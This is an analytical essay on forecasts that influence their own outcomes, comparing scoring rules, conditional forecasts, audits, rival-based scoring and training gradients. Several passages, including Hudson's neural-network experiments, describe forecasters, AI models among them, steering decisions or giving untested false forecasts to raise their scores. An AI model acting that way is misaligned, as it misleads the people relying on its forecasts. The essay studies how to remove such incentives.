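2. The real probabilities depend only on how far sideways the report is from the correct forecast. The further sideways it is, the further uphill they move, up to a fixed maximum.
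3. If the forecaster keeps her error within ε, she can move at most ε sideways. The real probabilities then rise no higher than the touching point, so her expected score is at most the honest payoff there.
4. If she moves 2ε sideways along the contour, the honest payoff for her report is the same as at the touching point, but the real probabilities are now further uphill.
5. The contour has hardly turned over this distance, so the payments for her new report still increase in almost the same direction. The uphill shift adds more to her expected score than the sideways error takes away.

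So the inaccurate report beats every report whose error is within ε. This holds however small the response function's sensitivity L is, as long as ε is small enough relative to L.

The error that no rule can exclude therefore grows in proportion to L when L is small. The construction in the proof gives an error of about 0.013L, measured as a distance between lists of three probabilities. At L = 0.1, this is like moving about a tenth of a percentage point from one party to another, which is too small to notice. The true minimum is probably larger. For any given rule with a smooth G, the ratio of stake to sideways penalty at the touching point is at least the radius of the circle, about 0.2. When the influence is small enough, some response function of sensitivity L then produces an error of at least 0.2L, or about 1.4 percentage points at L = 0.1. The limit for the Brier rule with three outcomes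 is 0.82L, so a better smooth rule could lower it by a factor of four at most.

Splitting the election into three yes/no questions, one for each party, doesn't solve this problem. If one forecaster answers all three, and her answers must add up to 100%, the sum of her three payments is a proper scoring rule for the three-party event. Her answer about B still affects A's chances, and her payment for the question about A gives her a reason to care about those chances.

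Separate yes/no questions can interact in the same way, and the exponential rule then distorts reports more than the Brier rule does. Suppose a forecaster answers two questions, and the principal scores each with K = 10. The first event has a 25% chance whatever she reports. The second has a 75% chance, which rises by a hundredth of a point for each point she adds to her *first* forecast. This influence is tiny, but her payment for the second question is so much more sensitive than her payment for the first that she reports 32% for the first event instead of 25%. Under the Brier rule she would report 25.25%. The limit of L/K thus holds only if each forecast affects only its own event. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* notes that an AI system's influence may compound when it makes many predictions.

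### Paying the same for every report

A constant scoring rule is an exception to the three-outcome theorem. It pays the forecaster the same amount whatever the report and the outcome, so no report earns more than the correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues point out that a constant rule is proper whenever a correct forecast exists, and they exclude constant rules from their analysis for that reason. Oesterheld and colleagues state their theorem for all proper rules, but their proof assumes that G is strictly convex, which a constant G is not. The theorem should therefore be read as covering only strictly proper rules.

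But a constant payment gives the forecaster no financial reason to be accurate or to find out the answer. A model in training likewise learns nothing from a constant score, because the score never produces an adjustment.

The principal can't solve the problem by making the payments almost constant, either. Multiplying a strictly proper rule by a tiny number shrinks the forecaster's stake in the outcome and her incentive to report honestly by the same factor, so if she cares only about her pay, her best report is the same whether the prize is a cent or a million dollars. A forecaster on a fixed salary may still be honest out of pride or concern for her reputation, and Chan proposes adding audits to the salary so that her only financial concern is the fine for misreporting.

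## Does it help to forecast the result of each possible decision?

The principal can ask for a conditional forecast, with one probability for each possible action, instead of changing the payment. This removed the prophet's dilemma in the Covid-19 example because the policy makers' reaction determined which probability applied but did not change any of the probabilities.

In the version where the authorities become steadily more likely to act as the forecast passes 50%, the sensitivity of 10 came entirely from their decision. For any set of possible actions,

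f(forecast) = sum over actions of (chance of the action after the forecast) × (chance of the event given the action).

If the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, it appears only in the first factor. A conditional forecast gives only the second factors, so the forecaster can get it right without knowing how the authorities react. Boeken and colleagues call an outcome "forecast-invariant" if its probability, given the action, does not depend on the forecast.

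### When every route runs through the decision

Forecast-invariance is easiest to check on a causal diagram, in which each arrow means "influences". In the simple Covid-19 case the diagram is a chain:

```
forecast ───► distancing order ───► infections
```

If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, there is a second route:

```
forecast ───► distancing order ───► infections
    │                                   ▲
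    └────────────► fear ────────────────┘
```

Boeken and colleagues' condition for guaranteeing a correct conditional forecast is that every route from the forecast to the outcome on such a diagram passes through the action. If the forecast can also affect the outcome through fear, there could be a case where no forecast is correct. For example, if the forecaster gives a 90% chance of many infections for at least one action, people could become so cautious that the true chance is 20% whatever the authorities do. If she gives 90% for neither action, people could relax, making the true chance 90% for both. If the authorities might take either action, at least one of her numbers is wrong in both situations.

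A hidden common cause of the action and the outcome creates the same problem. Suppose the authorities order distancing if the forecast is alarming or if their own hospital data are, and the data are alarming half the time. With distancing, many infections follow 40% of the time when the data are alarming and 10% when they are not. After an alarming forecast, the authorities always order distancing, so many infections follow in 25% of cases. After a reassuring forecast, they order it only when the data are alarming, so many infections follow distancing in 40% of cases. The chance of many infections given distancing therefore depends on the forecast, although the forecast directly affects only the order.

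If a forecast affects the outcome in some way other than through the decision, the forecaster can sometimes solve the problem by conditioning on more things, such as by giving a probability for each combination of a distancing order and a level of public alarm. But policy makers choose only the order. To use her probabilities, they would have to know how alarmed people will be, and that depends on what she publishes.

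Conditioning also helps little when the response to the forecast is nearly the same as the event. Depositors respond to a forecast of a bank run by withdrawing their money, and the forecast "if depositors withdraw their money, there will be a run" is uninformative. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. It is most plausible when one identifiable body makes the decision and few others read the forecast.

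### A false forecast that nobody tests

Even with a single route, a proper scoring rule does not make the forecaster honest. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy and asks an expert how likely each is to make a profit. Suppose solar has a 50% chance of making a profit and wind has a 25% chance, whatever the expert says. These probabilities come from an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. The company invests in whichever option gets the higher forecast, sees whether it makes a profit, and pays the expert by the Brier rule for her forecast about that option. It cannot score her other forecast, because it never learns whether the other investment would have made a profit.

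If the expert tells the truth, the company chooses solar and her expected score is −0.25. If she says 20% for solar and 25% for wind, the company chooses wind. Her forecast for wind is accurate, and her expected score is −0.25 × 0.75² − 0.75 × 0.25² = −0.1875. Misreporting solar raises her expected score by 0.0625 and halves the company's chance of a profit. An auditor would find nothing wrong with her record, because wind investments she rated at 25% would make a profit a quarter of the time.

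Her false number does not lower her score because the company never tests it. Overstating wind would not work as well, because she would have to put it above 50% and the company would then score the exaggeration. A report of 50% has an expected Brier score of −0.25 whatever the true probability, so she would gain nothing.

The log rule gives the same incentive. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) works through the example with that rule, and the honest expert expects a score of −0.693 while the dishonest one expects −0.562.

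Asking for a forecast of each decision's result can still reward a false forecast that harms the patient. The patient in van Amsterdam and colleagues' argument has a 40% chance of dying if doctors treat him and a 90% chance if they do not. Suppose a hospital asks a model for both risks, treats the patient if the model gives a lower risk with treatment, and uses the Brier rule to score the forecast for the option chosen. An honest model scores −0.24 on average. A model that puts the risk with treatment at 95% leads the doctors to withhold treatment, correctly predicts a 90% chance of death without it, and gets a better average score of −0.09.

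Boeken and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right about every action that might actually follow it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that will not follow it. The dishonest expert's forecast is observationally correct but counterfactually wrong. A customer can rely on it for the odds of the investment the company has made, but the company could not choose well without also knowing the odds for the investments it rejected.

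Markets have the same problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets", in which traders forecast the result of each option and the market cancels all bets on the options not taken. Each trader is paid according to how much he improves the score of the previous forecast. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the market forecasts a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind, and the last trader knows that solar's true chance is only 1/3. If he corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, where he has improved nothing, and he earns zero. If he also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and he earns 2/9 on average for his correction. He steers the company towards solar because the market's forecast was most wrong there, which has little to do with how predictable solar is. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead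 of 2/5.

### Why changing the formula is not enough

The energy expert's forecast for the chosen investment was correct, but with other ways of deciding, she would misreport that one too. Suppose the company invests in wind if the forecast for wind is at least 30%, perhaps because a lender insists on that figure, and invests in solar otherwise. Her honest forecast of 25% for wind leads to solar and an expected score of −0.25. If she says 30%, the company chooses wind, and she expects −0.0025 − 0.1875 = −0.19. Her best report for wind, the investment the company makes, is therefore five percentage points too high.

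Boeken and colleagues generalize this into an impossibility theorem about rules that score the expert on her forecast for the chosen action and the outcome that followed. For any such rule that meets one condition, there is some way of deciding under which a forecast that is wrong about the action taken scores better than the correct one. The condition is that a wrong forecast of one probability distribution can score better than an honest forecast of another that is harder to predict. The energy example meets it, because the wrong forecast scores −0.19, while honest forecasts score −0.25 for the harder distribution and −0.1875 for the easier one. Every strictly proper rule for yes/no events also meets the condition, because under any such rule honest forecasts of some events have higher expected scores than honest forecasts of others, and a slightly wrong forecast scores almost as well as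 the correct one.

The proof constructs a decision maker who takes the action whose outcome is easier to predict only after hearing one specific wrong forecast, and otherwise takes the action whose outcome is harder to predict. The forecaster must then choose between an honest forecast of the harder outcome and a slightly dishonest forecast of the easier one.

The result also holds if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. Suppose the energy company tosses a coin. On heads it picks solar or wind at random with equal chances, and on tails it follows the 30% threshold. The honest expert now expects a score of about −0.234, while the one who says 30% for wind expects −0.205.

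The theorem applies to a principal who knows that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, but does not know, or will not restrict, how the decision depends on the forecast. A principal who always takes the option that looks best is easier to advise well, but the Brier rule fails there too, as in the example of the untested lie about solar. Othman and Sandholm proved that no rule that treats the outcomes symmetrically can work for such a principal, so the payment has to favour the outcomes that the principal wants.

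### Paying a share of the result

The simplest payment of this kind is a share of the profit. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result for a principal who always follows the recommendation. If the expert owns part of the company, she wants it to choose the better investment and has no reason to understate how well solar would do.

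The table compares payments for the energy company, which earns one unit if its investment makes a profit and nothing otherwise. In every column, the expert reports the true probability for wind, 25%.

| Payment to the expert | Solar at 50% (true) | Solar at 20% | Solar at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for the chosen investment | −0.25 | −0.1875 | −0.29 |
| One point if the investment makes a profit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
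| Shares sold at a rising price | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.21 |

Under a flat share, no report earns the expert more than an honest one, so the rule is proper. But the expert earns as much by saying 70%, or any other figure above 25%, because the company still chooses solar. The rule is not strictly proper, so the company learns which investment is better but not how good it is.

In the last row, the company sells her shares that each pay one point if the investment makes a profit, on the same terms as the economist's inflation contracts. The price at which she stops buying, 50% for solar, again reveals her forecast. But the economist also paid a fine if inflation was high, while the expert pays no fine if the investment makes a profit. Adding one would change her honest payoff from q², which rises with the chance of success, to the Brier rule's −q(1 − q), which is also high for investments that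 are almost certain to fail.

A forecaster's preference for one outcome, which caused trouble earlier, is therefore useful when the principal shares it. Chen and colleagues show that a scoring rule can make an expert recommend the principal's favourite action exactly when some convex curve G ranks the possible outcome distributions as the principal does. Any principal who maximises an expected value meets this condition. A sports league that wants to set a handicap so that both teams have an even chance does not, because no convex curve is highest at 50%. An expert with any proper payment would rather recommend a lopsided match.

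#### More than two outcomes

Selling the expert shares at a rising price reveals the profit they expect. For a yes/no event, that expected profit gives the whole forecast. If profits can take many values, a principal might also want to know how uncertain the profit is. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no payment can reward the expert for reporting this uncertainty accurately without sometimes distorting the recommendation.

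Suppose that solar has an even chance of earning one unit or nothing, while wind is certain to earn half a unit, so both have the same expected profit. If the expert's honest payoff, G, were higher for wind, she would still recommend wind after a tiny improvement in solar's prospects, even though solar would then have the higher expected profit. So G must be equal for all distributions with the same expected profit. G is then flat between those distributions, so she has no reason to report one of them rather than another.

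The proof relies on differences between actions that can be as small as one likes. Boeken and colleagues escape it by assuming that the principal knows a minimum gap Δ between the expected values of any two actions. Profit and accuracy are both measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expert receives

profit + Δ × (accuracy of the forecast for the chosen action).

She loses more than Δ in profit if she steers the company to a worse action, and perfect accuracy earns her at most Δ. She therefore recommends the best action. Once the company has taken it, she maximises her pay by forecasting its result correctly.

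Suppose solar earns either 1 or 0 with equal probability and wind always earns 0.45, so solar's expected earnings are higher by 0.05. If accuracy is measured by the Brier rule, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an honest forecast has an expected accuracy of 0.75 for solar and 1 for wind.

| Weight on accuracy | Expert's pay if the company chooses solar | Expert's pay if it chooses wind |
|---|---|---|
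| 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 0.30 | 0.725 | 0.75 |

With a weight of 0.30, she talks the company out of solar because wind is easier to predict. With a weight of 0.04, she recommends solar but has little reason to be careful about the odds. If a full unit of pay is worth $10,000, overstating solar's chance of success by ten points costs her $4. A principal facing close decisions must therefore accept weak incentives for accuracy. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a large gap is easier to assume for a high-risk, high-reward choice, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign.

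#### What the principal has to know

To use profit shares, the principal must be able to state and measure what she wants, and the minimum gap is also required. She does not need to know the response function. Hudson objects that people often struggle to specify their preferences over all outcomes. The approach can also fail if the outcome changes the principal's preferences or her ability to report them honestly. For example, an expert whose pay depends on the principal's stated satisfaction would benefit from an outcome that made the principal easy to satisfy.

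The forecast must also affect the outcome only through the decision. Suppose solar has a 50% chance of profit when the forecast is 50%, and each point added to the forecast attracts enough customers to raise that chance by 0.2 points. An expert who buys shares at the rising price then does best by reporting 67%, which raises the true chance to 53%. The company benefits from the extra profit, but her forecast is about 13 points too high. Boeken and colleagues prove that a flat share of the result keeps the expert's interests aligned with the principal's even in such cases, but it does not keep the forecast correct.

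The same payments can be offered to several experts, but Oesterheld and Conitzer find that the experts must then be barred from selling shares short, which means betting that the project will fail. An expert who gained from failure might give advice that caused it. Ordinary prediction markets rely on traders who can bet in either direction, so this restriction rules them out.

### Deciding partly at random

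Under every payment that rewards the expert for profit, her forecast for wind is never tested if the company chooses solar, so she could put it at 10% or 40% and earn the same. Chen and colleagues prove that a company using a decision market cannot elicit honest forecasts for every option unless it gives each option some chance of being chosen. Two experts who disagree only about an option that the company will never take expect the same score from any report. The same report is therefore best for both, and it cannot match both their beliefs. With a single expert there are exceptions, but they are so sparse that an arbitrarily small change in her forecast would make the company give every option a chance.

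The company has to give every option some chance of being chosen and also divide the expert's score by the probability with which it took the action. The coin example showed that the first step alone is not enough. If the company picks the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10%, the expert's expected scores are as follows.

| Scoring method | Solar at 50%, wind at 25% (true) | Solar at 20%, wind at 25% |
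|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.244 | −0.203 |
| Brier score divided by the probability of the action | −0.4375 | −0.5275 |

Under the ordinary Brier rule she still gains by lying, but under the reweighted rule she loses 0.09 on average, the full penalty for a thirty-point error. When she understates solar, the company tests that forecast in only one case out of ten, but the penalty is then ten times as large. These cancel, so her expected score is the sum of the ordinary scores for both options, whichever one she makes more likely. She can still influence the decision, but doing so doesn't raise her expected score.

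Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they will neglect the others. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the assistant gives more weight to those rarely picked, each student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had graded them all.

The company doesn't have to announce its probabilities in advance. It can read the forecasts first, then choose any probabilities that give every option some chance and use them in the scoring, as long as the experts believe it will do this. The method also fixes Hanson's decision markets, and the company doesn't have to state what it wants. But the company sometimes has to make the investment it believes is worse, and the less often it does so, the larger the payments become. The next table assumes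 that each penalty is capped at $10,000.

| Chance of taking the worse option | Company's chance of a profit | Largest multiplier on the score | Expected cost to the expert of a ten-point misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 10 | $10 |
| 1% | 49.75% | 100 | $1 |
| 0.1% | 49.975% | 1,000 | 10 cents |

The company can bring its chance of a profit as close to 50% as it likes, but with a fixed budget, the expert's incentive to be honest shrinks in the same proportion. Hudson makes a similar point about training AI models, where very rare actions require very large amounts of data.

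The promise to randomise may also be hard to believe. Once the company has heard that solar is twice as likely to succeed, it has good reason to skip the lottery. If the expert expects that, she can again gain by lying about solar. Randomising would do even more harm in medicine. If doctors withheld a treatment from a random 10% of patients like the one described by van Amsterdam and colleagues, five more patients out of every hundred would die. Doctors accept random assignment in clinical trials because they do not yet know which treatment is better, but here they would be randomising after the model had predicted which is better.

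If the principal makes the decision herself, she knows the probabilities of the possible actions and can reweight the scores without knowing how forecasts affect those probabilities. If someone else decides, such as a government reacting to a public forecast, she has to estimate the probabilities, and dividing by an estimate introduces an error. For example, if the true probability of an action is 10% and her estimate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the estimate is right on average. But she multiplies the score by 20 or 6.7, which averages 13.3 instead of 10. This error again rewards the forecaster for steering the decision towards some actions. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate of the required weights exists, and they propose estimating the forecaster's error instead.

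## Can a forecaster be paid for its error alone?

A forecaster steers the event because of the honest payoff, so a principal might try to charge her only for the divergence, the loss from being wrong. Under the Brier rule she would lose only (p − f(p))², so she would lose nothing if her forecast was correct (p = f(p)), however unpredictable the event.

But the principal does not know f(p). Boeken and colleagues remark that if she did, she would not need a forecaster. She has to infer the error from something she can observe, such as repeated outcomes, evidence of what the forecaster really believed, or a rival's forecast.

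### Charging for the gap between forecast and frequency

Suppose the radio station announces the same forecast p on n mornings with the same traffic conditions, and jams occur on a fraction p̂ of them. Boeken and colleagues propose charging the forecaster

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The first part is the squared gap between her forecast and the observed frequency. On average this overstates her error, because even a perfect forecast differs from the frequency by chance. The second part subtracts an estimate of that chance variation, so the result equals (p − f(p))² on average for any n of two or more.

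With two mornings, the charge is the product of the two errors, (p − y₁)(p − y₂), where y is 1 if there was a jam and 0 if there was not. Each error averages p − f(p). If the outcomes are independent, the average charge is the product of the average errors, (p − f(p))². With more mornings, the formula averages the product of the errors over every pair.

Suppose she reports 70% and the chance after publication really is 70%.

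| Jams in two mornings | Probability | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 49% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One | 42% | −0.3 × 0.7 = −0.21 |
| None | 9% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

A negative charge is a payment to her. Her average charge is 0.0441 − 0.0882 + 0.0441 = 0. If she had reported 80% while the chance stayed at 70%, the three charges would have been 0.04, −0.16 and 0.64. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.01, the square of her ten-point error.

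This removes the economist's reason to exaggerate. With α = 0.4, she did best under the Brier rule by reporting an 80% chance of high inflation, which made the true chance 68%. Now she loses 0.0144 on average with that report and nothing with the correct forecast of 60%.

No formula can charge a forecaster for her error alone using a single outcome. For a fixed report p, her expected charge would be an average of two numbers, weighted by f and 1 − f, so it would be a straight line when plotted against f. The line would have to be zero where f equals p and positive on both sides, which is impossible. With two outcomes, the graph can be a quadratic curve, which is enough for the Brier divergence. The log rule's divergence contains f ln f, which no finite number of yes/no outcomes can reproduce exactly on average, so the method has no exact version for that rule. For numerical quantities such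 as rainfall, Boeken and colleagues give a similar formula based on the energy score, a proper rule that uses distances between predicted and observed values. It also requires at least two outcomes.

#### Forecasts for several actions

The method extends to conditional forecasts. The principal groups the outcomes by the action taken, calculates the charge for each group, and weights each charge by the group's share of the cases. Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster charged this way does best with a forecast that is correct for every action that might follow it, as long as such a forecast exists. Their proof allows the forecast to affect the outcome in ways other than through the decision, so the result can hold even if a Covid-19 forecast also frightens people.

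The energy company in the earlier example invests in wind only if the forecast for wind is at least 30%. Under the Brier rule, the expert gained by reporting 30% instead of the true 25%. If the company makes several such investments and charges her for her estimated error, the same report costs her 0.0025 on average, and the truth costs nothing. But when the company invests only in wind, a false report about solar also costs her nothing, though it no longer earns her more.

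Chen and colleagues proposed dividing her score by the probability of the action. This would test the forecast for solar too, but only if the company sometimes chooses solar at random. If the company never randomises, their method fails even for the chosen investment, while the divergence charge still works.

#### Imperfect estimates

Boeken and colleagues checked their formula on simulated data with two actions, whose true probabilities were 50% and 25%, and a decision maker who chose at random a third of the time. They compared the correct forecast, whose true divergence is zero, with one that was 20 percentage points too high for both actions, whose true divergence is 0.04. They generated 10,000 batches at each of several sizes from 2 to 46 cases. Their formula showed no bias. Simpler estimates, which replaced the unknown probabilities with observed frequencies, were biased in small batches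 and improved as the batches grew. Both forecasts were fixed, so the simulation did not test whether a forecaster could exploit the estimates.

The bias matters because a forecaster could exploit it. If the principal charges only the squared gap (p̂ − p)², the average charge is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))/n.

The second term is the Brier rule's loss from unpredictability, divided by n. Setting n = 1 gives the ordinary Brier rule, and setting n = 10 leaves a tenth of its reward for predictability.

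The same thing happens if the principal uses the correct formula but the outcomes are related. Suppose the economist publishes one forecast for two similar countries whose inflation rates are correlated. The average charge is then (p − f(p))² plus the correlation times f(p)(1 − f(p)). If the two outcomes always agree, the principal has in effect observed only one, and the economist has the same incentive as under the Brier score.

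| Share of the reward for predictability that remains | Economist's best report, α = 0.4 | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 68% |
| 50% | 67.1% | 62.9% |
| 25% | 63.1% | 61.3% |
| 10% | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| 0 | 60% | 60% |

The principal also has to decide which cases to group together before she sees the forecasts. Suppose she instead pairs any two events that received the same forecast. A forecaster who knows that one event is certain and another impossible could report 50% for both. The product of the errors would be −0.5 × 0.5, so the forecaster would earn 0.25 for two useless forecasts, while honest forecasts of 100% and 0% would earn nothing.

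Scoring on small batches is proper but very noisy. In the example with a correct forecast of 70%, the charge for two mornings has a standard deviation of 0.21, while a ten-point error adds only 0.01 to the average charge. With 100 mornings, the standard deviation for a correct forecast falls to about 0.003. Boeken and colleagues note that the variance does not affect whether the method is proper. A forecaster who dislikes risk might still prefer reports that make her pay steadier, and a principal would need large batches to judge how good a particular forecaster is.

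### Every correct forecast costs the same

Under this charge, the forecaster pays nothing at any fixed point, so in the bank example she would be indifferent between announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run. This is an improvement on the Brier rule, which led her to announce 100%, but it gives her no reason to choose 10%, the forecast under which the bank will probably survive.

Outside interests could easily determine which forecast the forecaster announces. Suppose a regulator can estimate the charge because it has many similar banks. In this example the forecast is never far from the probability it produces, so the most the forecaster can lose on average is 0.0066 points, by announcing 0%. If a point is worth $10,000, that is $66. Someone who would profit from a run could therefore persuade her to announce 90% with a very small payment.

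The regulator could use the same weakness to help the banks. If she adds a bonus of 0.01 points for each bank that survives, the forecaster does best by announcing about 9.4%, and the chance of a run is then 9.8%. Because the bonus is small, the forecast is off by less than half a percentage point. But the regulator has to know which outcome to reward, and the bonus has to outweigh any bribe.

When no forecast can be correct, charging for error does not help. In the Covid-19 example with a 50% threshold, every forecast makes infections either certain or impossible, so there is no unpredictability to remove from the score, and the charge equals the Brier loss. The forecaster still reports 50% and is wrong by 50 percentage points.

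### Auditing the forecaster

Inflation next year will happen only once, so the principal cannot repeat the economist's forecast. Chan considers investigating the forecaster instead. For example, investigators could subpoena a financial institution's documents to find out whether it misreported an economic figure.

In Chan's model, an audit is more likely to expose a larger misreport, and an exposed forecaster pays a fixed fine. Chan measures the misreport as the gap between the report and p₀, the probability that held before publication. At the highest detection rate in his calculations, the chance of exposure is the square of the misreport, so an audit exposes a ten-point misreport once in a hundred times and a one-point misreport once in ten thousand.

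Under a strictly proper rule, no fine fully removes the economist's incentive to misreport, because the expected fine is negligible for small exaggerations. With a fine of k points and the quadratic rule, Chan's formula for her best report in the drift model becomes

p₀ + α(2p₀ − 1)/(2k + 2 − 4α),

limited to the range from 0% to 100%. It holds when k is greater than 2α − 1. The table applies it to an economist with α = 0.6, who would report 100% if there were no audits.

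| Fine, in points | Best report | Resulting chance | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 72% | 1 in 25 |
| 1 | 67.5% | 64.5% | 1 in 178 |
| 5 | 61.3% | 60.8% | 1 in 6,400 |
| 20 | 60.3% | 60.2% | 1 in 109,000 |

The worst possible Brier score is −1, so the last row requires a fine 20 times as large as the range of scores, for a misreport that the audit will almost never catch. The economist must also believe that the principal would collect the fine.

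In the reversion model, a large fine can make the forecast less useful. Before publication, Chan's candidate has a 90% chance of winning, and a confident forecast keeps supporters at home.

| Fine, in points | Best report | Resulting chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.3% | 83.4% | 13.1 points too low |
| 1 | 75% | 80% | 5 points too low |
| 2 | 77.7% | 77.7% | 0 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 70.7% | 14 points too high |
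| 100 | 89.3% | 65.3% | 24 points too high |

The fine moves her report towards 90%, the report that counts as honest under Chan's audit. A fine of two points happens to move it to the forecast that is correct after publication, and a larger fine moves it past that forecast. A principal who wanted that forecast would have to audit against f(p), which requires knowing how voters respond.

#### Fixed pay and a fine

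The remaining incentive disappears if the principal pays a salary and adds audits, as Chan proposes. The forecaster can then influence only the expected fine, which is zero when she reports p₀. Any positive fine is enough because she has no competing incentive. With a $10,000 fine, a ten-point misreport costs her $100 on average, as it did under the quadratic rule with a $10,000 budget, but her chance of paying the fine no longer depends on inflation.

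The weakness is the audit. If it compares her report with what she privately believed, the auditor needs some record of that belief. A bank's internal models and emails might supply one, but a forecaster who expected an audit could keep her notes consistent with her published figure. She would also have no financial reason to do research, since someone who knows nothing and honestly reports 50% has not misreported. If the audit compares her report with the true probability, she has a reason to learn that probability, but the auditor must also be able to forecast the event.

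Chan acknowledges much of this. The model assumes that larger misreports are easier to expose, which presupposes knowledge of the true probability. In practice, a wrong forecast may look as plausible as a right one. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose such a cost on an algorithm.

### Paying the forecaster to beat a rival

Hudson's scheme pays each of two forecasters her own score minus the other's. Both are scored on the same event, so the honest payoff G(f) appears in both scores and cancels, leaving each forecaster with her rival's divergence minus her own. Suppose two experts advise the energy company, and solar has a 50% chance of making a profit and wind 25%. Under the Brier rule, a single expert gained 0.0625 by persuading the company to choose wind. With two experts who both forecast wind correctly, each would gain 0.0625 in her own score but lose it when the company subtracted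 her rival's.

When the experts disagree, the company in Hudson's main version believes the more favourable forecast for each option and then picks the option that looks best. If one expert puts solar at 20%, the company still uses the other's 50% and invests in solar, and the liar loses 0.09 on average. If both put solar at 20%, either of them can report 50%, bring solar back into consideration and collect 0.09 from the other on average. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning any pair of reports from which neither expert can gain by changing hers alone, the company takes the option it prefers and both forecasts for that option are correct. The company doesn't have to randomise or tell the experts what it values, and Hudson shows that no other scoring method that treats all outcomes alike and both experts alike achieves this. The proof assumes that both experts know the true probabilities.

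Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded influence by counting how a prediction changed the decision maker's choice. Networks trained this way scored best on the action taken, but their accuracy over all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With the competitive payment, both accuracy and results kept improving. A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to manipulate. The most effective treatment made two slightly different predictions from the same network compete, which reduced manipulation faster and further than training that only stopped rewarding influence. Because the rivals were versions of one network, neither was systematically better informed, so the experiment provides little evidence about contests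 between unequal forecasters.

### What each scheme needs

When there is only one forecast to publish, a second forecaster can take the place of repeated outcomes. Suppose the economist publishes her forecast, and a second economist reads it and submits her own in a sealed envelope. Nobody can react to the sealed forecast, so an ordinary proper rule gives the second economist a reason to report f(p) exactly. If the principal pays the first economist her score minus the second's, her expected loss is only (p − f(p))², and her best report is 60%. As with repeated outcomes, every correct forecast would give her the same expected payment.

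This depends on how much the second economist knows. If she always submits 50%, subtracting her Brier score always removes 0.25, and the first economist reports 80% as before. If her forecasts move halfway from 50% to the true chance, a quarter of the reward for predictability remains, and the first economist's best report is 63.1%.

With several options, a better-informed expert would steer the company towards the one her rival understands least. Suppose solar has a 50% chance of making a profit and wind has 45%, but the rival believes and reports that wind has only a 20% chance. If the better-informed expert claims 51% for wind, the company chooses wind. She loses 0.0036 for her own six-point error and gains 0.0625 from her rival's 25-point error, while the company's chance of a profit falls from 50% to 45%. Hanson's decision markets had the same flaw. Hudson leaves the case of unequal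 information as an open problem.

Forecasts for rejected options also remain partly unchecked. Under the log rule, if one expert put wind at less than about 8% when its true chance was 25%, the other could profit by claiming just over 50%, which would get wind chosen and pay them for the first expert's larger error. If the first expert's forecast is wrong but between 8% and 50%, neither expert gains by correcting it. The company can get honest forecasts for more options by sometimes choosing at random. Hudson's version lets it leave out any option it would never want to take, whereas Chen and colleagues' method required it to give every option some chance, even a disastrous one.

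Two rivals cannot raise their joint pay by colluding, because their payments always add up to zero. But if both would benefit from an investment in wind, they could agree to both report 20% for solar and each still expect a payment of zero, as they would if both reported honestly. Either could earn 0.09 by breaking the agreement, so it would hold only if they trusted each other or had more than that at stake outside the contest. Cooperation can also help the principal. When she averages the forecasts of three or more experts, one honest expert may be unable to correct the others, but Hudson shows that the guarantee holds again if groups of experts can act together against a liar.

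| Scheme | What the principal needs | Report that earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Charge estimated from outcomes | Two or more independent outcomes after the same forecast | Any correct forecast |
| Fixed pay and audits | Evidence of what the forecaster believed | The probability that the audit treats as honest |
| Score relative to a rival | A rival who knows as much and does not collude | The correct forecast, for the option chosen |

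The first scheme suits the bridge, since the station can compare many similar mornings. For next year's inflation, a principal could probably find two economists who read the same data, though they might both own the same bonds and so have the same stake in inflation.

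## Which ways of training a forecaster reward accuracy but not influence?

If the forecaster is a computer model, the principal can also keep the ordinary Brier score and change how the model learns from it. Developers train a model in small steps, each in the direction that would have improved its score. When forecasts affect the event, developers can calculate that direction either by treating the outcome that occurred as fixed or by also counting how a different forecast would have changed the outcome. The two methods use the same scoring formula but produce different models.

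### The same score, two gradients

Suppose a developer trains a model to do the economist's job, with α = 0.4, so that f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6). Machine-learning researchers call the slope of the expected score with respect to p its gradient. If the developer holds q, the chance of high inflation, fixed at the value that the forecast produced, the gradient is

2(f(p) − p).

If q changes along with p, the gradient gains another term:

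2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1).

The extra term is the forecaster's influence times its stake in the event. When the report is 70%, the chance of high inflation is 64%. With the outcome held fixed, the gradient is −0.12, so the report should fall. Influence adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes the total gradient +0.04, so the report should rise. The table shows both methods starting from 70%, with each step equal to half the gradient.

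| Step | Outcome held fixed | Influence credited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 64% | 72% |
| 2 | 61.6% | 73.6% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 74.9% |
| 5 | 60.1% | 76.7% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 78.9% |
| 20 | 60.0% | 79.9% |

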